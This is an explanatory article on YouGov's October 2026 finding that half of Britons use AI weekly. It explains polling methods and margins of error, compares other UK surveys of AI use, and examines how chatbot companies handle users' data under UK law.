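# YouGov's October 2026 survey on AI in Britain: widespread worry, and half the public using it weekly

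## What did YouGov find in October 2026, and how does such a poll work?

*Britons are concerned about AI*, published by the polling company YouGov in late October 2026, found that half of people in Britain use artificial intelligence (AI) every week. It also found that people in Britain have concerns about AI, especially over privacy and trust, but YouGov said this concern "does not appear to be stopping regular use".

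In everyday speech, "using AI" now mostly means using AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude, which answer questions or produce text and images on request. These tools reached the general public after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and pollsters have asked about them since.

The headline and summary of the October article give "half" rather than a percentage, so the survey figure could be 48% or 52%. They don't include how many people are concerned or how strongly, the wording of the questions, the number of people interviewed or the dates of the interviews. YouGov's other polls on AI, including one on trust in December 2025, can't supply the missing figures because YouGov asked different questions at a different time.

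A YouGov article usually ends with a note on how the poll was conducted. The note to YouGov (2026), a July poll on AI and health advice, states that YouGov interviewed 2,100 UK adults online on 13 and 14 July, and lists the characteristics used to adjust the results. YouGov belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of polling companies. According to the council's *FAQs About Polling*, members commit to publishing when and how they conducted a poll, how many people they interviewed, what they asked and who paid, along with detailed tables. They also agree to answer reasonable requests for more information.

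### How YouGov finds its respondents

YouGov has polled the British public online since 2000. Its respondents come from an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to answer surveys, which any adult can join. YouGov recruits through advertising, search engines, social media and member referrals, and it rewards each completed survey with points that members can eventually exchange for a small amount of money. YouGov's *Panel Members* counts over 30 million registered members worldwide. For the UK, the Food Standards Agency's *Consumer Insights Tracker Technical Report*, which describes a government survey run on the same panel, gives over 400,000 active members, fewer than one UK adult in a hundred.

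YouGov uses what it calls active sampling, according to its *Methodology*. It selects a group of members who together resemble the adult population in age, gender, education and other respects, and only those members can answer. If more members qualify than it needs, YouGov considers how recently each of them took a survey, how recently they took one on the same subject, and how often they respond to invitations. According to *The Sample*, an older technical note on the UK panel, software calculates every 30 minutes how many invitations to send for all the surveys that still need people. A member who responds may get a different survey from the one that triggered the invitation, for instance because that one has already filled up.

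This matters for a subject like AI because, if people could choose to answer a poll about it, enthusiasts and opponents would presumably respond in large numbers, while those with no strong feelings would stay away. The British Polling Council considers who chooses the respondents more important than the exact method of selection. It says a poll whose organiser chooses them is likely to be more reliable than one on a newspaper's website that anybody can answer. Active sampling keeps people from choosing polls by topic, but it doesn't address the earlier choice to join an online panel, which most people never make.

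For a survey of the general population, YouGov typically aims for 1,000 to 2,000 respondents and takes one to five days to collect the answers. It discards responses from people who answer too quickly, contradict themselves or give the same reply to one question after another.

YouGov then weights the answers, counting some more than others so that the sample matches the population. In a British voting poll (YouGov, 2025), the sample of 2,348 included 353 people in social grade C2, roughly the skilled manual workers. They made up 15% of the sample, but YouGov's target for that group was 21%, so it counted them as 493 people, giving each answer a weight of about 1.4. The sample had too many people in grades A and B, mostly managers and professionals, so YouGov counted those 818 people as 657, giving each answer a weight of about 0.8.

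To illustrate the effect of weighting, suppose that 60% of the managers and professionals used AI every week and 45% of everybody else did. The sample would put weekly use at 50.2% before weighting and 49.2% after weighting by social grade. That one-point correction is modest, but the real procedure corrects for several characteristics at once. YouGov normally weights its general surveys by age, gender, education, region and social grade. Its political polls also weight by past vote and attention to politics.

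### The margin of error

Even a perfectly drawn sample would miss the true figure by a little, because chance decides who ends up in it. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that chance in sampling alone would produce. At the usual 95% level of confidence the formula is:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here *p* is the share of people who gave a particular answer, as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far results would typically fall from the true share if the pollster drew many samples. The formula uses 1.96 because such results follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of the true share.

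For the October headline, *p* is about 0.5, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25. With 2,000 respondents, 0.25 divided by 2,000 is 0.000125. Its square root is about 0.0112, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points. A result of 50% would then mean roughly 48% to 52%. The margin is 2.7 points with 1,287 respondents, the number YouGov interviewed for the general questions in its December 2025 poll, and 3.1 points with 1,000. Because the margin shrinks with the square root of *n*, a pollster needs four times as many people to halve it. The margin is largest for a share of 50%. If only 10% of the 2,000 had given some answer, the margin on that figure would be 1.3 points.

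The margin of error is much larger for smaller groups within a poll. Anthony Wells of YouGov warns in *How not to report opinion polls*, a guide for journalists, that a poll of 1,000 may contain fewer than 100 people under 25, and that a group of 100 has a margin of about ten points either way. Any claim about AI use among young people that rests on one ordinary poll deserves caution for that reason alone.

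YouGov quotes a margin of roughly 4 points for 1,000 people, which is wider than the formula gives, though for 2,000 it quotes about 2 or 2.5. Weighting probably explains part of the gap at 1,000. A sample in which some answers count for 1.4 and others for 0.8 carries less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. By the standard approximation, the social-grade weights in the 2025 voting poll make its 2,348 respondents equivalent to about 2,260 unweighted ones. Weighting on many characteristics together reduces the effective sample size further.

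### Why the formula is only an approximation here

The formula assumes a random sample, drawn by chance from a list covering nearly the whole population, such as postal addresses. With an opt-in panel, nobody knows what chance a given adult had of being on it, and anyone who never signed up had no chance of answering. The British Polling Council acknowledges that, strictly, a pollster can calculate a margin of error only for a random sample. It adds that quota samples, in which the pollster fills set numbers of people of each type, have historically shown errors of similar size. The 2.2 points are therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for the effect of chance, but they don't cover errors from other sources, which are the main difficulty.

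YouGov's polls underestimated the Conservative vote at the 2015 general election. Its review found that its samples had too few women and too many people who had voted Labour in 2010, and that it had weighted inadequately by region. Correcting any one of these problems would have moved the result by 0.2 to 0.7 points. YouGov had also drawn its samples from members who had completed an earlier political survey, which left out some of those less interested in politics. A larger sample drawn the same way would have reduced random error but not these errors, which push every poll in the same direction.

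Everyone on YouGov's panel is online, which is an obvious concern for a question about AI. YouGov weights its results to all adults, including those without internet access, and says that independent research finds the views of people with and without access "mostly indistinguishable". That is much less convincing for weekly AI use than for opinions on taxes or the health service, since people with no internet connection can hardly use ChatGPT. When YouGov weights by age, 75-year-olds who fill in online surveys represent those who have never been online, and the two groups are likely to differ in their use of AI. In a hypothetical case where 5% of adults were offline and none of them used AI, a survey that found 50% weekly use among the rest would overstate the national figure by 2.5 points, slightly more than the margin of error for 2,000 people. Interest in technology could have a similar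 effect among people who are online, and YouGov does not normally weight by it.

The alternative to an opt-in panel is a random sample, which costs more. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey of 1,427 adults in Great Britain that used a panel open only to people at a controlled sample of addresses from the Royal Mail's master database, so nobody could volunteer for it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, chose the same kind of design for an American survey of AI use in October 2026 because it reduces self-selection bias. Some of that bias remains, since people selected at random can still refuse. But if an opt-in panel and a random sample give different estimates of how many people use AI, the random sample deserves more trust, other things being equal.

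### How the question shapes the answer

Wording can change a result by more than any of this. Verian gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok as examples of AI tools. The national statistics office, ONS (2026), instead told its respondents that AI is a technology that learns to perform tasks by processing large amounts of data. Someone who has never opened a chatbot might answer no when given the first description and yes when given the second, thinking of a satnav or a film recommendation.

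The share of people counted as weekly users also depends on which purposes are included. YouGov's earlier article, *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, reported that 26% of Britons used AI at least weekly for personal or leisure reasons and 18% did so for work or study. People could belong to both groups, so the share using AI weekly for any purpose could have been anywhere from 26% to 44%. Without the wording of the October question, it is unclear whether "half" covers every purpose, so it can't safely be compared with either figure.

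Pollsters also have to decide whether to supply the answers. A prompted question offers a list to choose from, while an open question lets people answer in their own words. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an American poll, used a prompted question to ask how often people use AI tools, with set frequencies starting at several times a day. A list does little harm when the question is about frequency, but it can seriously distort answers about what worries people, because they tick things they would not have thought to mention and rarely write in things the list omits.

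YouGov's account of its voting polls explains that naming a small party in the question can artificially boost its support, while leaving out a party with real support can suppress it. The company therefore checks with an open text box before it adds a party to the list. YouGov has also asked open-ended questions about AI, using an automated interviewer with more than 1,200 UK adults. In that exercise, 32% raised misuse and harm, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. YouGov does not present that group as nationally representative, so the percentages are best read as a sign of what comes to mind unprompted.

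The prominence of privacy and trust in the October survey could partly reflect how the question was asked. If YouGov offered a list that included privacy, the result shows that many people recognise it as a concern when they see the word. If people named privacy unprompted, it probably comes to mind more readily. It is unclear from the summary which method YouGov used.

### Two shares at one moment

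A poll like this can establish, give or take the errors above, how many people use AI weekly and how many say they are concerned at the time of asking. Showing whether either number is rising takes at least two polls with the same wording and method, and even then small changes can't be distinguished from chance. Between two polls of 2,000 people, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.1 points, so a move from 48% to 50% could easily be noise. An article on the London School of Economics blog quotes a House of Lords committee that in 2018 criticised the media for over-emphasising such small shifts in party support.

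The share of people who worry about AI and the share who use it weekly can't show how concern affects use. YouGov's remark that concern does not appear to be stopping regular use is fair as a description of the half who use AI every week. Some of the other half may have no need of AI or no interest in it, and some may stay away because they are worried about their privacy. The headline would be the same whether worry had kept millions of people from using AI or nobody at all. To tell these apart, a pollster would at least have to compare use among worried and unworried people, and ask the non-users why they don't use it.

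## How many Britons use AI every week, and what for?

Estimates of weekly AI use in Britain run from 35% to 68%. The two random-sample surveys that asked about frequency both point to roughly 43% or 44% last winter, somewhat below the half that YouGov found.

The larger of the two comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy. DSIT (2026) wrote to 83,694 addresses chosen at random from the Royal Mail's list and got usable answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 59% of adults had used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images or other material on request, in the previous three months. Of those users, 75% used it at least once a week, which works out to 44% of all adults.

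That multiplication assumes that users who answered on paper were as likely to use AI weekly as those who answered online, because DSIT asked only the online respondents about frequency. But 97% of the users answered online, so the result would stay between 43% and 45% whatever the rest would have said. The error from chance in a sample this large is only about half a percentage point.

Verian's December 2025 poll found that 11% of adults used AI tools more than once a day, 10% about once a day and 22% a few times a week, a total of 43%. Another 15% chose the next option, "a few times a month". There was no option for once a week, and people who used AI tools that often may have chosen either of the last two answers, so the share using them at least weekly could in principle have been anywhere from 43% to 58%.

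The lowest estimate comes from Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, an online survey for the BBC in which 58% had used generative AI and 35% used it weekly. The highest comes from *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study. Of its 2,002 respondents, 93% had used an AI chatbot, and 73% of those users, or 68% of the whole sample, did so weekly.

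Other surveys of AI use did not give a weekly figure. In June 2026, 33% of adults told the ONS that they had not knowingly used AI in the past 12 months. Ofcom, the communications regulator, put the share who use AI tools at 54% in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026). A poll in City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* found that two-thirds of voters had used tools such as ChatGPT or Claude. In December 2025, 34% of adults told YouGov that they had used AI tools "frequently" over the past year, and another 25% had used them occasionally.

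| Survey | Date | Sample | What counted as AI | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Published late October 2026 | Opt-in panel, online | AI | Weekly | "Half" |
| ONS | June 2026 | Random, from people who had answered earlier official surveys | Any AI, if used knowingly | Past 12 months | 33% had not used it |
| City AM | June 2026 | Voters | Tools such as ChatGPT or Claude | Ever | 66% |
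| DSIT | November 2025 to March 2026 | Random addresses, online and paper | Generative AI | Past three months; weekly | 59%; about 44% |
| Verian | December 2025 | Random-sample panel, online | AI tools | Usual frequency | 43% at least a few times a week; 33% never |
| Enock and Margetts | December 2025 | Opt-in platform, online | AI chatbots | Ever; weekly | 93%; 68% |
| YouGov | December 2025 | Opt-in panel, online | AI tools | Past 12 months | 34% frequently; 25% occasionally |
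| Ofcom | September to November 2025 | Online panels and face-to-face interviews | AI tools | Current use | 54% |
| Ipsos | April to May 2025 | Online, ages 16 to 75 | Generative AI | Ever; weekly | 58%; 35% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread between surveys disappears when they measure use over the same period. "Ever used" includes people who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and didn't go back. The share who had ever used AI was 23 points higher than the share who used it weekly in the Ipsos survey, and 25 points higher in Enock and Margetts'. City AM's 66% is therefore compatible with YouGov's finding that half the public uses AI weekly.

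The definition of AI can matter even more. In *AI skills for life and work general public survey findings*, a government-published survey of 1,189 adults, 73% had used some kind of AI in the past month, but only 35% had used generative AI. The 38-point difference comes entirely from the definition, because both figures cover the same respondents and period. DSIT found that 54% of adults had used a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa in the last three months and 14% had used a robotic device such as a self-guiding vacuum cleaner, but it did not count people who had used only those as users of generative AI.

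The ONS used a very broad definition of AI, which respondents saw once, before the questions. Its examples are virtual assistants, personalised recommendations for products, music and television, chatbots, facial recognition that unlocks a phone, self-driving vehicles and medical diagnostic tools. The ONS has revised the definition several times since November 2023. It dropped Google Bard as an example of a chatbot, added self-driving vehicles, and rewrote the opening description in August 2025.

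Taken literally, that definition counts nearly anyone with a streaming subscription as an AI user. Yet a third of adults reported no use to the ONS, the same share who told Verian, under a much narrower definition, that they never used AI tools. This is probably because the ONS asked about use that people recognised as AI. They probably thought of chatbots and perhaps Alexa, not the software that picked their next television programme.

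Search engines have made it harder to distinguish people who knowingly use AI from those who use it unknowingly. The broadband news site ISPreview, quoting Ofcom's findings, reports that 75% of online adults read AI-generated search summaries at least sometimes. Since about 95% of adults are online, that is roughly 71% of all adults, compared with the 54% who say they use AI tools. At least one adult in six therefore reads AI-written text without saying they use AI. Many people seem to be aware that this happens. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, based on a June 2026 survey, 70% of adults thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to.

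So "half use AI every week" is a reasonable description of deliberate use. The share of people who encounter AI output in a given week must be much higher, but a survey that relies on people noticing it can't measure that share.

### Who is missing from the sample

The ONS interviewed 3,510 people in June 2026, from a random selection of 8,710 households, and reports a 40% response rate. This isn't comparable with DSIT's 21%, because the ONS selected from people who had already completed one of its earlier surveys, while DSIT wrote to addresses with no prior contact. If half of those originally approached had taken part in the earlier survey, the ONS's overall response rate would be 20%. Verian's 24% has the same limitation, since it is the share of existing panel members who answered. All three surveys invited people at random, but most of those invited did not take part.

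An online-only survey also misses people who don't use the internet. If 6% of adults were offline and used no AI, a result of 50% would fall to 47% of all adults (0.94 × 50%). The true correction is probably slightly smaller, since DSIT found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the last three months and around 4% had never used it.

DSIT also accepted answers on paper, so its results can show how much an online-only survey would overstate AI use. Of the people who had used generative AI, 97% answered online, compared with 86% of those who had not. So out of every 100 adults, about 57 users and 35 non-users answered online. Without the paper questionnaires, DSIT would have put use at about 62% instead of 59%. That three-point difference is too small to explain a range of 35% to 68%.

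Enock and Margetts's sample has a more serious bias. They recruited through Prolific, a platform where people sign up for studies and claim places on a first-come, first-served basis. They matched the sample to the population by age, gender and region, but 59% had a degree and 89% rated their own digital skills as good or very good. Around 80% used chatbots at least monthly, whereas in DSIT's survey 59% had used generative AI in the last three months. The high share of graduates explains little of that gap. Among DSIT's respondents, 75% of graduates had used generative AI, compared with 48% of people with other qualifications, so a sample that was 59% graduates would give about 64%. Most of the gap is presumably because people who do online studies for money are more likely to use AI, whatever their education. Enock and Margetts warn that their overall rates of use are unlikely to represent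 the UK population.

YouGov's panel is also opt-in, which could inflate its "half" in the same way, but the December 2025 figures give some reassurance. That month, 37% of YouGov's respondents said they hadn't used AI tools in the past year, while 33% of Verian's random sample said they never used them. If AI enthusiasts were overrepresented on YouGov's panel, YouGov should have found fewer non-users than Verian, but it found slightly more. The questions weren't identical, and the panel could still contain too many heavy users among those who do use AI. But YouGov chooses whom to invite and weights by education, and its result is very different from Prolific's.

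### Growth or method?

The 35% from Ipsos comes from interviews done in April and May 2025, although the report came out in February 2026 and Enock and Margetts cite it as a 2026 study. The rise to YouGov's half therefore took about 18 months, not the eight or nine since the report came out, which makes growth a much more plausible explanation. The 15-point difference is far too large to be plausibly due to chance in two polls of ordinary size.

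Weekly use had been rising quickly before then. According to the BBC's *Generative AI and Audiences*, the full report on the Ipsos survey, one adult in ten used generative AI weekly in January 2024. That implies a rise of 25 points in about 15 months, so another 15 points in the following 18 would be a slowdown. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that weekly use across Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US rose from 18% to 34% between two annual surveys. Ofcom's figures show a steeper rise, from 31% using AI tools to 54% in a year, but Ofcom changed its method in between and describes its trends as indicative only.

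Most of the increase from 35% in spring 2025 to 50% in October 2026 is probably real. Steady growth between those dates would give 42% or 43% in late January, around the middle of DSIT's fieldwork, and DSIT found 44%. The known differences between the samples also make the rise from Ipsos's figure to DSIT's look smaller than it was. Ipsos left out everybody over 75 and everybody offline, two groups that hardly use generative AI, and DSIT included both.

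The last six points of the rise, from DSIT's 44% to YouGov's half, are less certain to be real growth. DSIT counted only generative AI, but YouGov may have asked about AI in general, and a few people who regularly use Alexa but not generative AI would be enough to account for much of the gap. Verian's result also raises doubt, because if a fair number of its respondents used AI once a week but ticked "a few times a month", weekly use may already have been near half in December 2025 and may have grown little since.

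A pollster could measure the effect of wording by splitting one sample at random on the same day, asking half about "AI" and the other half about "generative AI such as ChatGPT", and comparing the answers. The second round of DSIT's annual survey should also help. If it repeats the question this winter, weekly use of 50% or more would suggest that YouGov's figure reflects growth, while another 44% would make method the better explanation.

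All of these surveys rely on people's own accounts of how often they use AI. The BBC report cites one check on those accounts, an Ipsos service that uses software to measure which websites and apps people visit. It found that 13.1 million people in the UK used OpenAI's products in April 2025, a little over a quarter of internet users. Copilot had 2.1 million users and Gemini 1.2 million. Together, the three products had at most 16.4 million users in the whole month, or about a third of internet users. In the survey at about the same time, 35% said they used generative AI every week.

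Some respondents may have overstated how often they use AI. They may also have counted AI built into search engines and other apps, which the measurement leaves out, as the BBC report acknowledges. Claimed weekly use seems to be higher than weekly use of the well-known chatbots, and the same may apply to YouGov's finding that half the public uses AI weekly.

### What people use AI for

Surveys differ on whether Britons use AI more for work and education or for personal purposes. When the ONS asked in which areas of life people had used AI over the past 12 months, work or education came first, at 41% of adults, followed by home at 27% and hobbies or interests at 23%. In Verian's poll, 58% of adults used AI tools for personal purposes, 30% for work and 20% for education or study. DSIT found that 83% of generative AI users had used it for personal reasons and 54% for work, equivalent to about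 49% and 32% of all adults.

The categories probably explain most of this. The ONS combined work with education but split private life into several categories, so someone who asks ChatGPT about a boiler is counted separately from someone who asks about chess. When private life is a single category, it ranks ahead of work.

Looking things up is the most common use. In Verian's poll, 55% of all adults used AI tools to find information or research a topic. Writing letters, emails and other short messages came next at 29%, followed by making pictures or videos at 21%, summarising documents at 20%, studying at 17% and writing reports or essays at 15%. Only 6% used them to write computer code. The BBC reported a similar order. Among users of AI, 56% used it to answer questions, 35% to write emails, social media posts and the like, and 34% to summarise text.

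In DSIT's results, the most common activity was writing or editing documents, reported by 58% of users, or about 34% of adults. This agrees with Verian's results better than it appears to, because Verian split writing into short messages and long documents. Between 29% and 44% of adults would have done at least one of the two.

#### Advice and company

Estimates for personal advice vary more than those for any other use. In Verian's poll, 13% of adults used AI tools for personal or financial advice, 12% for support with health, fitness or mental health, and 5% for legal or financial issues; 21% used them for at least one of these. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, a July 2025 poll of 2,189 adults aged 16 to 75, found that 18% had ever used AI for advice on personal problems and 9% had used it as a substitute for a therapist or counsellor.

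DSIT found that only 10% of generative AI users, or 6% of adults, had used it for support with emotional or relationship issues in the last three months. That is far lower than in Enock and Margetts' study, where 31% of weekly users turned to chatbots for personal and emotional support at least occasionally. The Prolific sample may explain part of the gap, but its bias should matter less here than for overall use, because both figures are for people who already use AI. The difference in the questions probably matters more. Enock and Margetts asked about five purposes one at a time, each with a scale from "never" to "very often", and their description of personal support included help with important decisions. DSIT asked users which activities they had used AI for over three months. A person who once asked a chatbot whether to take a new job might well say "occasionally" in the first survey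 and not think of it in the second.

The accountancy and consulting firm EY (2026) reports that half of its UK respondents had "consciously used AI as part of health or wellness experience" in the previous six months, about four times Verian's 12%. EY's wording could cover a fitness app or a clinic's booking system, so Verian's figure is a better measure of how many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms, though it also includes fitness.

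Fewer people use AI for company. Ofcom found that 12% of AI users, or 6–7% of adults, used the tools for conversation. In Ipsos's July 2025 poll, 11% of adults had used AI as a companion or someone to talk to. When DSIT asked generative AI users why they used it, 3% gave companionship as a reason.

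## What worries people about privacy, and is the worry well founded?

About one in five adults uses AI tools for advice on personal, financial, legal or health matters, so chatbot companies hold a lot of information that people would normally keep private. When the ONS asked in June 2026 how AI could negatively affect people's lives, 77% of adults chose the use of their personal data without consent, and 63% chose a greater risk of cybercrime. Only the difficulty of telling whether news or information is fake ranked above the use of personal data, at 81%.

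The question was about what AI could do, and respondents could choose as many answers as they liked. People can agree that something could happen without worrying about it. In the same survey, 38% thought AI brings more risks than benefits, so at least half of the people who chose the personal-data answer did not share that view.

Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI* comes closer to measuring worry itself. Of the 2,074 UK adults the consumer organisation surveyed in May 2026, 72% were fairly or very worried about the security of the data they share, 71% about how businesses collect and use data about them, and 69% about how businesses use AI in ways that affect them.

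Only the last of these questions mentioned AI, and it produced the lowest figure, although more people were "very worried" about AI (31%) than about either of the other two (26%). Much of the privacy worry in surveys on AI is therefore probably about companies and data in general. The share of people concerned about how businesses collect and use their data rose from 60% in August 2023 to 71% in May 2026.

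### What people say when there is no list

Which? also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Of those worried about the security of their data, just over half mentioned criminals hacking it, stealing it or using it to scam them. People worried about how businesses use their data most often mentioned not knowing what happens to it, having it sold to other companies and lacking control.

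Their reasons for worrying about AI were different. Around a third expressed general distrust, often saying little more than "I don't trust AI". Others mentioned errors, deliberate misuse by companies or criminals, convincing fakes, and the difficulty of reaching a human in customer service. A few comments on misuse referred to customer data, but Which? does not list privacy as a separate reason.

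Privacy was also far from the top theme in the open-ended interviews that YouGov's automated interviewer conducted in the second half of April 2026. Privacy, data use and surveillance came up in 18% of the 1,263 conversations. YouGov gives shares for 12 of the 14 themes, and eight of those came up more often than privacy. Everyday productivity was the most common, at 53%, and jobs came up in 31%.

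The gap between 18% and 77% does not measure how much a list inflates worry, because the two surveys differed in almost every other way too. The interviewer began by asking people what they would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, which probably made them think more about society than about their own data. The interviewees had also all agreed to chat with an AI. People who dislike telling things to a chatbot would presumably have declined, so this unrepresentative sample may understate concern about privacy.

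YouGov also seems to have sorted answers into themes only roughly. The one quotation it prints under privacy is about social media manipulating people's political views, which has little to do with personal data.

Even so, far fewer people would probably bring up privacy themselves than would choose it from a list, so a list could explain much of its prominence in YouGov's October survey. The worry still isn't trivial, since 42% of adults told King's College London in June that they limit their use of AI, largely because of privacy and security.

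Whether the worry is justified depends on what people mean by "privacy". They may be worried about how a company uses what they type into a chatbot, about companies having collected personal information from the internet to train AI, or about other people using AI to watch or defraud them.

### What happens to a message

Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, the company stores messages to ChatGPT on servers abroad, including in the United States. It also collects the user's IP address, type of device and general location. Conversations normally stay in the account until the user deletes them. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google keeps conversations with Gemini for 18 months by default, and users can change this to three months, three years or no time limit.

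AI companies' employees or contractors may read users' messages. OpenAI gives a limited number of authorised people access to investigate abuse or security incidents, to help users or fix faults, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google has human reviewers read some Gemini chats, judge whether the answers were poor or harmful, and suggest better ones. It disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, but this alone would not remove a name or address the user had typed. Both companies advise people not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

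OpenAI may also use messages to train its models. This is on by default for personal accounts, including paid ones, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Users can opt out by switching off "Improve the model for everyone" under Data controls in Settings. They keep their chat history, but the change applies only to new conversations, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Rating an answer with a thumbs up or down can still let the company train on the whole conversation.

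The equivalent setting in Gemini is called Keep activity. When it is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback, but Gemini loses its connection to some other services, such as Google Workspace. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that date, they had to choose before they could continue using Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

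ChatGPT and Gemini also offer temporary chats, which the companies do not use for training. OpenAI may keep these for up to 30 days for safety, and Google keeps them for 72 hours.

#### Advertising

A message to ChatGPT can now also affect which ad appears below the answer. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported on 6 June that OpenAI had begun showing ads in the UK on the free version and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI asks for consent before it uses past chats to personalise ads. People who refuse still see ads, which OpenAI chooses based on their current conversation, location, time of day and type of device.

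According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, people can avoid ads only by paying for a more expensive plan or accepting a free version with fewer messages and no image tools. Advertisers see totals, such as views and clicks, but not conversations. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes.

#### Deletion and disclosure

Deleting a conversation does not necessarily delete every copy. OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days unless it needs to keep them for legal or security reasons, or has already unlinked them from the user's account to train on them. If a human reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it. Anthropic removes deleted chats within 30 days, but may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user has allowed training.

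Courts and police can obtain conversations too. Under its *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026), OpenAI gives user data to governments only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* records 75 government requests for content in the second half of 2025. The company disclosed data in 62 of those cases, covering 84 accounts, which is fewer than one in a million of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 content requests in the first half of 2026, nearly twice as many.

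Those figures exclude private lawsuits, in which OpenAI (2026) promises to notify users before it discloses anything, where that is legally possible and appropriate. They also exclude reports the company makes on its own initiative. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation cases, compared with the 794 government requests of all kinds it received. It monitors what people type for fraud, illegal activity and misuse, and its privacy policy allows it to share data with authorities or other third parties if it decides someone has broken its terms.

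An ordinary user's conversations are therefore very unlikely to end up in court. But by their own account, the companies keep users' messages, let staff read some of them and reuse them, so worries about those practices are well founded. Outsiders also can't easily check whether employees follow the companies' policies.

Private data can also leak by accident. In March 2023 a software bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said it might also have revealed payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period. The company took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug and notified the people affected. Shortly afterwards, Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT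 was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks.

### What UK law requires

People who chose "without consent" in the ONS survey may be surprised that UK law often doesn't require consent. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, a company needs a lawful basis for using personal data, and consent is one of several. Another is a contract with the user, which covers reading a question to answer it. A third is "legitimate interests", which allows a company to use data without asking if it has a legitimate purpose, needs the data for it, and does not override the person's interests and rights.

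OpenAI and Google rely on legitimate interests rather than consent when they train models on users' conversations, so the training setting can be on by default. Consent would require a clear, affirmative action from the user, as Digiday notes in its coverage of ChatGPT's ads, and a switch that is already on doesn't meet that standard.

The law also gives people the right to get a copy of their data, to have it corrected or deleted, and to object to uses based on legitimate interests. Since 19 June 2026, people have also had the right to complain directly to the company, according to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2026). British users of OpenAI's and Google's services would complain to an American company, because both firms make their Irish subsidiaries responsible only for users in the European Economic Area and Switzerland.

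The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and insists that data protection principles apply to new technologies as well as old ones. It can impose large fines. Bevan Brittan reports that the ICO fined the online forum Reddit £14.47 million for unlawfully processing the data of children under 13.

However, its detailed rules for AI are still unfinished. In May 2026 the ICO (2026) was developing a code of practice on AI and separate guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Brandstätter (2026) reported in *Personalization of AI chatbots becoming focus of UK data watchdog, official says* that an official had also expressed interest in how chatbots accumulate information about individual users over time.

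### Personal data in the training material

AI companies may hold data about people who have never used a chatbot. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*, the company trains its models partly on public web pages, forums, blogs and posts, which may include personal information. It excludes sites that collect personal details in bulk, filters the rest, and trains its models to avoid answering requests for private information about individuals.

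OpenAI says a model doesn't keep copies of its training data, only numbers adjusted to reflect patterns in it. But it also removes duplicates to reduce the risk of a model repeating that data, and it accepts that answers sometimes include information about people who appear many times online. Public figures are therefore probably much more exposed than someone who once posted on a gardening forum.

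The 77% have a strong case on this point. "Using their personal data without consent" fairly describes what OpenAI does with public web pages, since it again relies on legitimate interests rather than consent. That can be lawful. *Decoding the ICO's Generative AI guidelines*, a guide by the law firm Hamlins, says legitimate interests is the only basis the ICO accepts for collecting web data to train AI.

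But the ICO also expects developers to show that they need to collect data this way. It calls the practice "invisible processing", which is particularly risky because people can't exercise their rights over data they don't know a company has. When the ICO consulted on the subject, it received very little evidence of measures that would reduce this risk.

People can ask OpenAI to stop using information about them, but they need to identify that information, for instance with web addresses or examples of ChatGPT's answers. The company then weighs the request against other considerations, such as freedom of expression. Switching off "Improve the model for everyone" doesn't affect data from the web. The loss of control is real, but it's much less clear that it harms most people in practice.

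### Fraud, leaks and surveillance

People fear hackers even when AI is not involved. In August 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government body, asked 4,225 people to pick the greatest risks of data use from a list. The most common choice was insecure storage leading to hacking or theft, at 57%, followed by the sale of data for profit, at 55%, according to CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024). Fewer people chose surveillance (37% of men and 28% of women). People aged 55 and over were more likely to choose hacking than those under 35 (69% compared with 42%).

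Recent news may have raised these figures. Respondents who recalled a news story about data most often mentioned breaches and leaks, including one at the Police Service of Northern Ireland. That month the force had accidentally published the surnames, initials and roles of all 9,483 of its officers and staff in a spreadsheet released in response to a freedom of information request. The leak, for which the ICO later fined the force £750,000, did not involve AI.

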